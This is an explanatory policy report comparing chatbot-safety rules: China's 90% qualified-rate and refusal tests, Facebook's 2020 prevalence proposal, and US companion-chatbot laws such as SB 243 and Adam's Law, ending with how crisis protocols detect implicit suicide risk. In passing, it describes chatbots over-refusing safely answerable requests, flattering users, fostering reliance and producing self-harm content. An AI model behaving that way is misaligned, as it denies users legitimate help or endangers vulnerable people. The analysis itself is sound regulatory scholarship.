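The same limit on test prompts can allow different rates of unsafe replies in production, depending on the model. Based on the self-harm rates that Williams and colleagues measured, a 1% failure rate on the test would correspond to about 110 unsafe replies in 10 million for GPT-5 and about 285 for GPT-5.4, if each model's production failures were proportional to its test failures. The real gap between the models could be narrower or wider.

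The margin for sampling error matters a lot when the sample is small. Suppose a regulator checks 300 at-risk conversations against a 1% limit. If the operator must show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the limit, it fails with even one harmful response. If the regulator must show with the same confidence that the rate is above the limit, it needs to find at least seven. Between one and six, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A legislature would probably want the regulator to carry that burden before imposing a large fine, but could put it on the operator if a breach only led to a bigger sample.

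### China's 90% test

China has a national standard with actual numbers, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a general content standard, not a mental-health limit. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight under the heading of "socialist core values", including subversion, terrorism and pornography
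- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, one of which is endangering someone's physical or mental health
- two that apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as psychological counselling

The main measure is the qualified rate, the share of sampled outputs that contain none of the 31 risks, and it must be at least 90%. To measure it, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Assessors then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 for a technical check with keywords or classifiers. The model has to reach 90% on both checks.

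Two more tests measure refusals. The provider builds one bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse. Assessors draw at least 300 from each. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions in the first sample and at most 5% of those in the second.

| Choice | How GB/T 45654-2025 settles it |
| --- | --- |
| Harm | Any of 31 risks, all with equal weight |
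| Denominator | Answers to the sampled test questions |
| Threshold | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Material | Test questions, judged on the model's raw output before any filter |
| Who measures | Mainly the provider, though officials also test models |
| Margin for sampling error | None: 900 good answers out of 1,000 pass |
| Consequence | A finding of non-compliance in an assessment used for filing |

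Using a pair of refusal tests is sensible because a limit on harmful output alone rewards over-refusal, declining or deflecting requests the chatbot could have answered safely and usefully. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the questions it must refuse but fail the test on questions it should answer.

### A recommended standard and a compulsory filing

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)* (LexisNexis China, 2017) requires companies to implement mandatory standards, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. Missing the 90% mark is therefore not an offence in itself.

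However, providers of generative AI services must file them with the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. According to its introduction, GB/T 45654-2025 supports this filing, along with testing and evaluation. Under its 2024 predecessor, Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a provider that filed a service was to assess it and submit the report. A provider could in principle ignore the recommended standard, but would then have to persuade the regulator in some other way that its service was safe.

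Press accounts suggest that the recommended standard works much like a mandatory one at launch. Every AI model operating in China must pass a test before its public launch, according to 9to5Mac (2025), which relays the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* relays a 2024 Financial Times report that the CAC was testing models itself, with many questions on politically sensitive topics.

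By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications that use models already filed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). One of the newly filed services offers human-like interaction, a category for which China issued separate rules in 2026.

Authorities act against providers that skip the filing and against those whose chatbots produce particular kinds of content. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review, reports that Chongqing regulators ordered two websites to stop offering generative AI in July 2024 because they had not completed a safety assessment or filed. In March 2026 the Wuxi regulator summoned a company for similar failures, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026). Shanghai regulators summoned the companion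 app Zhumengdao in June 2025 over vulgar exchanges with its virtual characters. None of these actions was reportedly based on a qualified rate below 90%.

It is less clear how the numeric limits apply after launch. Providers must monitor their services and reassess them after important updates, but the standard sets no maximum harm rate for live use. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026) reports that police inspected registered services and that most operators had concentrated on reducing inappropriate responses but lacked verifiable controls over their models' output.

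### How much the test would catch

A service whose true qualified rate is exactly 90% passes a single 1,000-question check about half the time (53%, if the answers are independent and the judges make no mistakes) and passes two independent checks about 28% of the time. Cutting its chance of passing one check to 5% would require a pass mark of about 916 instead of 900. This flaw is fairly minor, because the check can still separate somewhat worse services from somewhat better ones. A service with a true rate of 88% passes one check only about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% almost always passes.

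Pooling 31 risks into one rate is a much bigger problem for protecting people in crisis. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about danger to physical or mental health. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten of those, so a service could fail every one and lose about one percentage point. If it answered 95% of the other questions acceptably, it would still score about 94%.

The 20 questions need not mention suicide either. The category also covers physical health, so a provider could ask only about poisons and unsafe medicines.

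The standard also does not set how much weight health gets. The minimum numbers for all 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider with a 2,000-question bank can choose the other 870. If all of those were about health, health questions would make up 44.5% of the bank, compared with 1% at the minimum of 20. In a larger bank, their share could fall below 1%. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions. With 20 health questions among 20,000, a draw of 1,000 would contain one on average, and about 36% of draws would contain none.

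The refusal tests don't close this gap. The bank of questions that a model must refuse has to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups, so it can omit requests for self-harm instructions. The other bank, of questions that a model should answer, must include at least 20 about health, but 20 is only 4% of a 500-question bank. A model could refuse all 20 and usually stay within the 5% allowance for refusals if it answered nearly everything else.

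A reply can also contain only acceptable content and still treat a distressed user badly. If someone says they want to die and the model replies that it can't discuss the subject, the reply probably contains none of the listed risks. For counselling services, the list includes content that "cannot help the user", which might cover such a reply, but that risk does not apply to a general assistant. Because the test consists of questions, it also reveals little about reliance that builds up over months.

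Actual question banks may be much better than the minimum, and officials can ask whatever they like. A legislature that copied the design for mental health would still want to set a separate pass mark for each serious risk and test each one with far more than 20 questions. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 18, a model that answered safely only 80% of the time would pass about one time in five.

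### Facebook's 2020 proposal

A similar question arose for social media before it arose for chatbots. *Charting a Way Forward* (Bickert, 2020), a white paper on regulation outside the United States by Monika Bickert, then Facebook's vice president for content policy, set out several options for governments. Under one option, platforms would publish each year the prevalence of content that violated their policies and make reasonable efforts to keep it below a set threshold. A company that exceeded the threshold might face closer oversight or have to produce an improvement plan, with fines for repeated, systematic failures.

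Bickert proposed counting views of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, since one hateful post seen by millions does more damage than twenty that only their author sees. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so this distinction matters less. Severity is still a problem, because a reply that gives instructions for suicide and a reply that omits a hotline number each count once unless the law weights them differently.

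Facebook preferred rules on systems and procedures. Bickert warned that numeric targets create stronger perverse incentives, because a company that faces fines for a bad number has more reason to neglect whatever the number leaves out. It might define harmful content more narrowly, make reporting harder or look less carefully. She cited a tool Facebook built that found terrorist propaganda posted years earlier. Removing that material raised the average time that removed propaganda had spent online, so a penalty tied to this average would have discouraged the company from building the tool. A chatbot operator that improved its detection of at-risk users could likewise see its measured harm rate rise.

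The warning was sound, but it also suited Facebook. According to BNN Bloomberg (2020), the company already enforced most of the measures the white paper called for. The Jakarta Post's *EU threatens tougher rules on hate speech after Facebook meeting* (2020) reports that Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, rejected the proposals as "not enough: too slow, too low in term of responsibilities". He objected to how little responsibility Facebook would accept, which is not an argument against numeric targets.

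In *Facebook's White Paper on the Future of Online Content Regulation*, Douek (2020) agreed that companies may chase a numeric target and lose sight of its purpose, but said Facebook's voluntary figures had the same flaw. The company presented rising counts of removed posts as progress, though outsiders could not verify the counts or tell how many removals were mistakes. Her argument also applies to chatbots. AI companies already publish safety scores of their own choosing, so they will have an incentive to look good on a number even if a legislature doesn't set one.

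Just Security's *An Ambitious Reading of Facebook’s Content Regulation White Paper* was more sympathetic to procedures. It expressed hope that open-ended duties would lead platforms to give outside bodies real authority over content decisions, but acknowledged that the same openness could let companies make uninspired changes that meet only a minimal reading of the law.

### The case for a number

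That risk of minimal compliance is the best reason for a numeric limit. In their inspections, Chinese police found that some companies' practices differed significantly from their written policies. Written policies don't count toward compliance with a harm-rate limit, at least when someone competent measures the rate.

A limit also lets the operator choose the method, and Facebook's experience suggests that this freedom is useful. Bickert reports that when regulators asked Facebook to structure its reporting tools in specific ways, some of the changes made people less likely to report dangerous content quickly. A statute that dictates the wording of a crisis message could go wrong in the same way, and operators would have to keep using that wording until the legislature amended the statute.

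A numeric limit may suit chatbots better than social media. Bickert objected to treating platforms as publishers because they carry other people's speech and can't approve each post in advance. A chatbot operator chooses the model and its instructions, and can check a reply before the user sees it. It is arguably fairer to hold a company to a failure rate for its own product's output than for posts by its users.

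Harm rates would also be useful to the public. A parent choosing between two companion chatbots learns little from knowing that both have a crisis protocol, but could learn a lot from two harm rates measured in the same way. This requires both a common definition and published results. China has made progress on the definition. Researchers built the *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) benchmark from the 31 categories in the standard's predecessor and used it to compare ten Chinese models. But the CAC's notices list only which services have filed, not how they scored. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tests models for safety but reports most results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. American companies publish scores under their own names but use their own definitions.

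Finally, legislators who set a numeric limit must say how much failure they will accept. Douek argues that errors in content moderation are unavoidable and that regulators should choose openly which kinds they prefer. A law that permits one harmful response in every 10,000 at-risk conversations would be hard for politicians to defend, but a law that requires only a protocol also permits harmful responses, without limiting how many.

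## What California, New York and later laws require

New York and California enacted the first US state laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and neither sets a numeric limit on harmful responses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, in May as part of the state budget. It took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 243, in October, and it has applied since January 2026. Both laws are only a few pages long, so individual words matter a lot.

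### Which chatbots the two laws cover

New York regulates "AI companions". The act, available online as AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), defines them as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions that the user did not invite, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems whose main purpose, in design and marketing, is efficiency, research or technical assistance.

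California's definition depends more on what a chatbot can do than on what its makers intended. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that cannot discuss mental health or other topics unrelated to the game, and some smart speakers.

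This difference matters for general assistants such as ChatGPT. In New York, an operator could argue that its assistant is mainly a research tool. That argument is weaker in California, where the exemption covers only bots with no other use. A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected to this breadth and asked whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews would meet a social need. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) that a mock interview would not normally count, but that the law should cover general-purpose models because people do become attached to them.

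### A protocol as a condition of operating

Both states bar operators from offering a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol. New York's protocol must include "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. It must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline when it detects them (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025).

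California requires a protocol for keeping the chatbot from giving users content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The law therefore covers what the chatbot produces as well as what the user types. This brings it closer to a harm-rate limit, but it sets no maximum rate for self-harm content.

If an operator's chatbot still produced self-harm content in one of every 50 at-risk conversations, the operator could say that it maintained a protocol, and a plaintiff would have to argue that a protocol that fails so often doesn't qualify. A court might well accept that argument at a failure rate of one in 50 and reject it at one in 100,000, but the statute sets no numeric limit.

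The referral duties also differ in what triggers them. New York's duty arises "upon detection", so an operator whose reasonable classifier misses a suicidal message has probably not broken the law. California's duty arises when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the operator owed a referral even if its system never detected the message, although the operator would answer that the statute requires only a protocol that provides for referrals.

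In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that operators could not know what counts as a sufficient protocol. EFF also argued that the rule regulates speech by its content. If so, the rule would have to survive strict scrutiny, the US constitutional test that requires a state to have a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive means. EFF accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling purpose but said the rule was too imprecise.

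A harm-rate limit would be more precise, but it might be more vulnerable to the rest of this objection. The committee explains that a law is content-based if officials must examine what a message says to decide whether a violation has occurred. Officials enforcing a harm-rate limit would have to examine the content of every reply they sampled.

### Notices, publication and reports

New York requires operators to tell every user that they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day. It must also appear at least every three hours in a continuing interaction. California's SB 243 requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. For users the operator knows are minors, it requires disclosure in every case, a reminder every three hours to take a break,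 and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

California operators must also publish details of their protocols. From 1 July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The reports must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols, and may not contain anything else.

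Under that last restriction, an operator could know how many of its users showed suicidal thoughts but be unable to include the figure in its report. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the results are not on the list of things to report. The state would therefore learn how many referrals the chatbot made, but not how many users needed one or how many received a harmful reply.

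Article 47 does not require operators to publish or report anything, and it sets no rule for how they measure suicidal thoughts. New York's attorney general therefore has to find evidence of violations in other ways, such as complaints, investigations or product testing.

### Penalties and lawsuits

New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and to impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, which goes to a suicide prevention fund. Article 47 gives users no right to sue. SB 243 gives the attorney general no enforcement role but allows anyone injured by a violation to sue for an injunction, legal fees, and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater.

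A single violation that lasted a year could cost an operator about $5.5 million in New York, however many users it affected. In California, at $1,000 per violation, an operator would owe the same sum only after 5,475 violations. A death would lead to a much larger claim for actual damages, but the family would have to prove that the operator broke the statute and that the breach caused the death. Proving this could be hard if the chatbot had sent many referrals, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did for Adam Raine. The family could still sue for negligence or under product-liability law, because SB 243 leaves other legal duties in place.

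TechNet's coalition wanted only California's attorney general to enforce the law. It argued that private lawsuits would punish trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a three-hour notice, and that companies would learn more from a single regulator than from confidential settlements. The first argument seems overstated, since a plaintiff must have suffered an injury. The second is more persuasive. The Character.AI settlement, for example, ended a case on undisclosed terms.

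| Duty | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect and address what users express | Preventing self-harm content, with referral |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | Users who might be misled, and all known minors |
| Publication | None | Details of the protocol |
| Annual report | None | Referral count and protocols, from 1 July 2027 |
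| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured people, $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
| Maximum harm rate | None | None |

### How SB 243 lost a count and its audits

Earlier drafts of California's SB 243 came closer to regulating outcomes. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the 28 March 2025 version, and the Assembly's privacy committee analysed the 3 July version.

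| Provision | March 2025 | July 2025 | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers to report | Times the operator detected suicidal thoughts in users, and times the chatbot brought up suicide | The same two counts | Crisis referrals issued |
| Audits | Regular, by a third party | Regular, by an independent third party, with a public summary | None |
| Target of the protocol | Suicidal thoughts that users express | The same | Self-harm content that the chatbot produces, plus referral |
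| Features that reward heavy use | Reasonable steps to prevent them | The same | No rule |

The closest any version came to counting harm was a count of the times a chatbot itself raised suicide. The measure would have been crude, because a chatbot that gently asked a despairing user about suicidal thoughts would have counted the same as one that suggested suicide. The draft also didn't require a total from which to calculate a rate. Even so, a sudden increase at one company would have given the state a reason to ask questions, and referral counts don't show such an increase.

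The trade groups objected that the reports and audits would add significant expense for general-purpose models without reducing risk much. The Assembly committee countered that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal thoughts and presumably knew how often those systems were triggered. It acknowledged that audits might be costly but said they would stop companies from "grading their own homework".

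By 4 September, amendments had replaced the audits with self-reporting, cut back the notices, and exempted smart speakers and some video games, according to Bennett's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote. The amended bill also required a count of referrals instead of the two earlier figures. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025) acknowledges that the Assembly's changes "significantly narrow" the bill. It still includes a letter of support in which the state's psychiatrists praise the bill for making operators report detected suicidal thoughts, although the bill no longer required this.

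Several supporters withdrew within days. Tech Oversight warned in *SB 243* (2025), a letter dated 7 September, that the weakened bill could give parents "a false sense of protection", and objected to the loss of the audits and the long wait for reports. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew, as Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The pediatricians wrote that the bill risked becoming "an empty gesture" unless lawmakers restored protections such as the audits. The psychiatrists continued to support the bill.

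Lima-Strong's reporting best explains why the bill changed. Industry groups were also fighting a stricter bill, AB 1064, and several came to support SB 243 as the alternative after winning concessions. Two people briefed on the talks told him that the governor's office had been consulted on the amendments. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, confirmed he was working closely with that office and said he needed the governor's signature to get any protections at all. It is therefore reasonable to think the cuts were made to get the bill passed. The public record does not show who asked for each cut, including who wanted to drop the count of times the chatbot raised suicide. TechNet, the most prominent critic of the audits, continued to oppose the bill after they were removed.

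The state's own costs are an unlikely explanation, because according to Bennett's analysis, the public health department expected to collect and publish the data with its existing staff.

After the law was signed, Newsday quoted Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, calling it "basically a Nothing Burger", while OpenAI praised it for setting clear guardrails.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm. According to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Newsom said he vetoed the bill because such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban the products for minors altogether.

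He had a point about the wording. A language model that encourages self-harm once in ten million conversations is capable of encouraging it, and a company that has measured this rate can hardly call the next case unforeseeable. Read literally, the bill set a maximum harm rate of zero. A court might have read it more leniently, but companies would have had to launch their products without knowing how leniently.

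### What ten more states added

By September 2026, ten more states had passed companion-chatbot laws. Hawaii's was already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares all 12 laws. All of them require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help, and most prohibit offering the chatbot without one.

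Some of the new laws cover more products. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any chatbot that simulates human conversation, even if it does not sustain a relationship. Several states have also extended the protocol to other dangers, including severe emotional crises, violence towards others and eating disorders.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require the protocol to include escalation for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. The 2025 laws lacked this requirement, so an operator could send the same hotline message repeatedly. Oregon's law is the most specific of the three. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the chatbot must provide an "additional intervention", which the operator must choose using clinical best practices and expertise. Relying on clinical judgment seems sensible, although it will make violations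 harder to prove than a missing hotline number.

California's SB 243, in its section on annual reports, and Hawaii's law both require "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal ideation. New York's law does not. Legal summaries disagree about which states require scientific methods, and Tobey and colleagues leave out California. They write that, apart from Oregon's, only Hawaii's law refers even indirectly to clinical practice, through its requirement for evidence-based methods.

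Connecticut's law takes much the same approach as the bill Newsom vetoed. It forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" any of a list of harmful interactions, whereas most states that protect minors require reasonable measures to prevent certain outputs. Tobey and colleagues describe the list as broader than those in the other states. It includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. A general-purpose chatbot that comforts an anxious teenager and suggests breathing exercises might count as offering such services. The problem with the word "capable" is greater in Connecticut because many chatbots routinely give this kind of support. The simplest way to comply would be to exclude minors.

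A similar dispute arose in California over the word "prevent". In January 2026, Padilla proposed SB 300, which would replace SB 243's requirement of "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content for minors with a duty to prevent it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) records the industry's objection that this would fundamentally alter the legal standard before anyone had seen how the original worked in practice. The standard would indeed change, because a company that took reasonable measures but sometimes failed would violate an unqualified duty to prevent.

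Other additions restrict what a chatbot may claim to be. Washington requires operators to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several states prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, as do at least eight separate state laws on AI in mental health care. Colorado also prohibits chatbots from posing as lawyers, dietitians and other licensed professionals.

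### Colorado's rules

Colorado has spelled out its law's requirements in more detail than most states. On 11 August 2026 the state's Department of Law, headed by the attorney general, proposed rules for the chatbot law and for a separate law on automated decisions. The chatbot rules cover disclosures, age checks, protections for minors, prohibited content and annual reports, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Proposes Detailed Rules Implementing New ADMT And Chatbot Laws* (2026).

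Colorado's legislature did not require the attorney general to write rules for chatbots. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) notes that the attorney general chose to write them, including rules on what the annual report must contain. Operators must file these reports from 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *The Statute Was the Threat. The Rule is the Invoice* (2026). If the statute allows it, a future attorney general could require operators to report a harm rate with a common definition without a new law.

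The department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Companies and consumer groups wanted opposite changes. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses needed at least 12 months after the final rules to comply. The attorney general had said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise was undefined and not binding. He also asked the department to clarify that "repeated" violations means systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. This request is reasonable because a chatbot will always make some errors. However, the department would need to know roughly how often the chatbot fails to tell whether a failure is systemic, and process duties were supposed to make measuring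 that unnecessary.

On the other side, EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. Parents had already criticised the statute itself. Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reports that they considered phrases such as "reasonable measures" too weak and wanted the legislature to strengthen the law in 2027.

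Colorado adopted final rules in the second half of November 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion on them, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. A court order in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays enforcement of the law on automated decisions, but not of the chatbot law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

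### Adam's Law in California

California considered two more chatbot bills in 2026, both on children's safety. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 2023 passed the Assembly by 66 votes to 8 in May. On 30 August, at Padilla's request, the Senate moved it to the inactive file, where it stopped (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026). The next day the legislature passed Padilla's SB 1119, with Wicks as one of its authors, so SB 1119 seems to have replaced her bill. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

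Adam's Law is much more detailed than SB 243. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit children to do the following from 1 July 2027:

- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them
- maintain a crisis protocol to reduce any material risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child
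- limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the setting
- take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour

The 14 behaviours include encouraging self-harm, discouraging breaks, flattering excessively and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Lawmakers have thus tried to address sycophancy and reliance, which crisis referrals do little to prevent. An operator must either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone.

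When an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, California's statute requires it to do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided that this would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line. An operator could choose the crisis line every time. It must tell a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. News reports have simplified these rules. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

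The independent audits that lawmakers had cut from SB 243 also returned. The first are due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for products released later, and then every two years. Auditors must report whether the operator has followed its policies as well as established them, and describe the tests it used to evaluate its safeguards. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

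These provisions will produce more evidence about outcomes than SB 243 does. The risk assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm, name the public benchmarks the operator consulted and describe any of the operator's own tests. But the law doesn't require a particular test or set a passing score, and the operator doesn't have to publish the assessment. An operator could find that its chatbot encouraged self-harm in 2% of test conversations, take measures it considered reasonable, and release the chatbot.

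Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings or the 14 behaviours. These suits have no $1,000 minimum, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

OpenAI and Pinterest supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Trade groups had complained about burdensome duties, overlap with SB 243 and disproportionate costs for startups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*. The audit exemption partly addresses the complaint about startup costs, but smaller companies must still meet the other requirements.

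Minors in California may lose some protections for six months in 2027. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour break reminders. The law sets no date for this deletion, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new protections for children begin. Unless another statute fills the gap, minors will have only SB 243's general protections during those months. Adults will continue to have only those protections afterwards, unless an operator applies the children's rules to everyone.

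### Federal law and China

Congress could override all of these state laws or add to them. The GUARD Act, as introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it encourages suicide or self-harm, with fines of up to $100,000. The bill has the same problem as Connecticut's law because it doesn't specify how often a chatbot must encourage suicide to count as one that does.

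Federal pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, is the main threat to the state rules. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to propose federal legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Trump told the advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws. Adam's Law fits that exception well, but New York's Article 47 and SB 243 fit it less well because their crisis protocols also protect adults.

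China sets numeric pass rates for AI-generated content in general, but it too relies on procedures to protect people who confide in chatbots. Its measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, provide for contacting a user's guardian or emergency contact in a crisis. Neither New York's law nor California's SB 243 requires the operator to contact anyone, so the user has to decide whether to call the hotline. Adam's Law provides for contacting parents, but not an adult user's family or friends.

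Contacting someone else can help a user who ignores every hotline message. But it requires operators to collect contact details before any crisis, and it makes false alarms more harmful. At-risk messages are so rare that even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. An unnecessary hotline message is a minor annoyance, but a mother who gets a call by mistake could be told that her child is suicidal. An operator would therefore want a person to check each alarm before calling.

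## What a crisis protocol does and whether it helps

Twelve states have passed laws requiring companion-chatbot operators to have a crisis protocol, but most specify little about its contents beyond a referral. In a hypothetical conversation, an adult asks a companion chatbot for help with job applications. Over an hour, he mentions that he isn't sleeping and has stopped answering his friends. Then he writes that his sister would get on fine without him, and asks for a shorter cover letter. The operator has to decide how the protocol will detect that he may be at risk, judge how serious the risk is, respond, refer him to a service, and then either continue the conversation or bring in someone else.

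### Detecting the signal

A product's language model may detect risk while writing a reply, or a separate classifier may flag the message. The mental-health chatbot Ash uses both methods, and an audit by Stamatis and colleagues supports this. Among 20,000 conversations, the classifier missed 80 in which clinicians later confirmed suicidal or self-harm content, but the model still gave crisis resources in 77 of them.

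A fuller version of that audit adds a check of 600 random conversations, whether or not either system had flagged them. Clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. This is encouraging, but with so few cases, a product that failed to give resources to 39% of at-risk users would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right.

The man in the example has not said that he wants to die. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) distinguishes explicit statements of suicidal thoughts from implicit ones, which use metaphor, sarcasm or hints. Models miss implicit statements much more often than explicit ones. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1, now an old model, responded appropriately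 to 96.1% of explicit statements but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

One likely reason is that an indirect remark has many innocent meanings. A man who says his sister would get on fine without him might be planning to move abroad. At-risk messages are so rare that a classifier sensitive enough to flag every such remark would produce mostly false alarms, which gives operators a reason to set a higher threshold. Another likely reason is the research behind these systems. According to *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025), earlier work on social media mainly examined posts in which people openly disclosed suicidal thoughts. The request for a cover letter also draws the model's attention away from the remark, because companies train models to do what the user asks.

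Some users write about self-harm in a code of their own. One Ash user had explained a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages.

The duties in New York and California depend on what a user expresses, so they offer little to people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts. A meta-analysis cited in *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation* estimated that only 46.3% of people with such thoughts disclose them. The share might be higher with chatbots, because people in one experiment reported less fear of disclosing things to an interviewer they believed was automated.

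### Risk that builds up over many messages

Sometimes no single message is alarming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 is at risk, and that each of five remarks about sleep, appetite, friends and so on is three times as common among at-risk users as among everyone else. After one remark, the probability that the user is at risk is about 0.3%. After all five, the odds have risen by a factor of 3^5, or 243, and the probability is about 20%. A classifier that scores each message separately and flags anything above 5% would never flag this user. One that added up the evidence would flag him at the fourth remark. (This treats the remarks as independent. People who sleep badly often eat badly too, so the real probability would be lower.)

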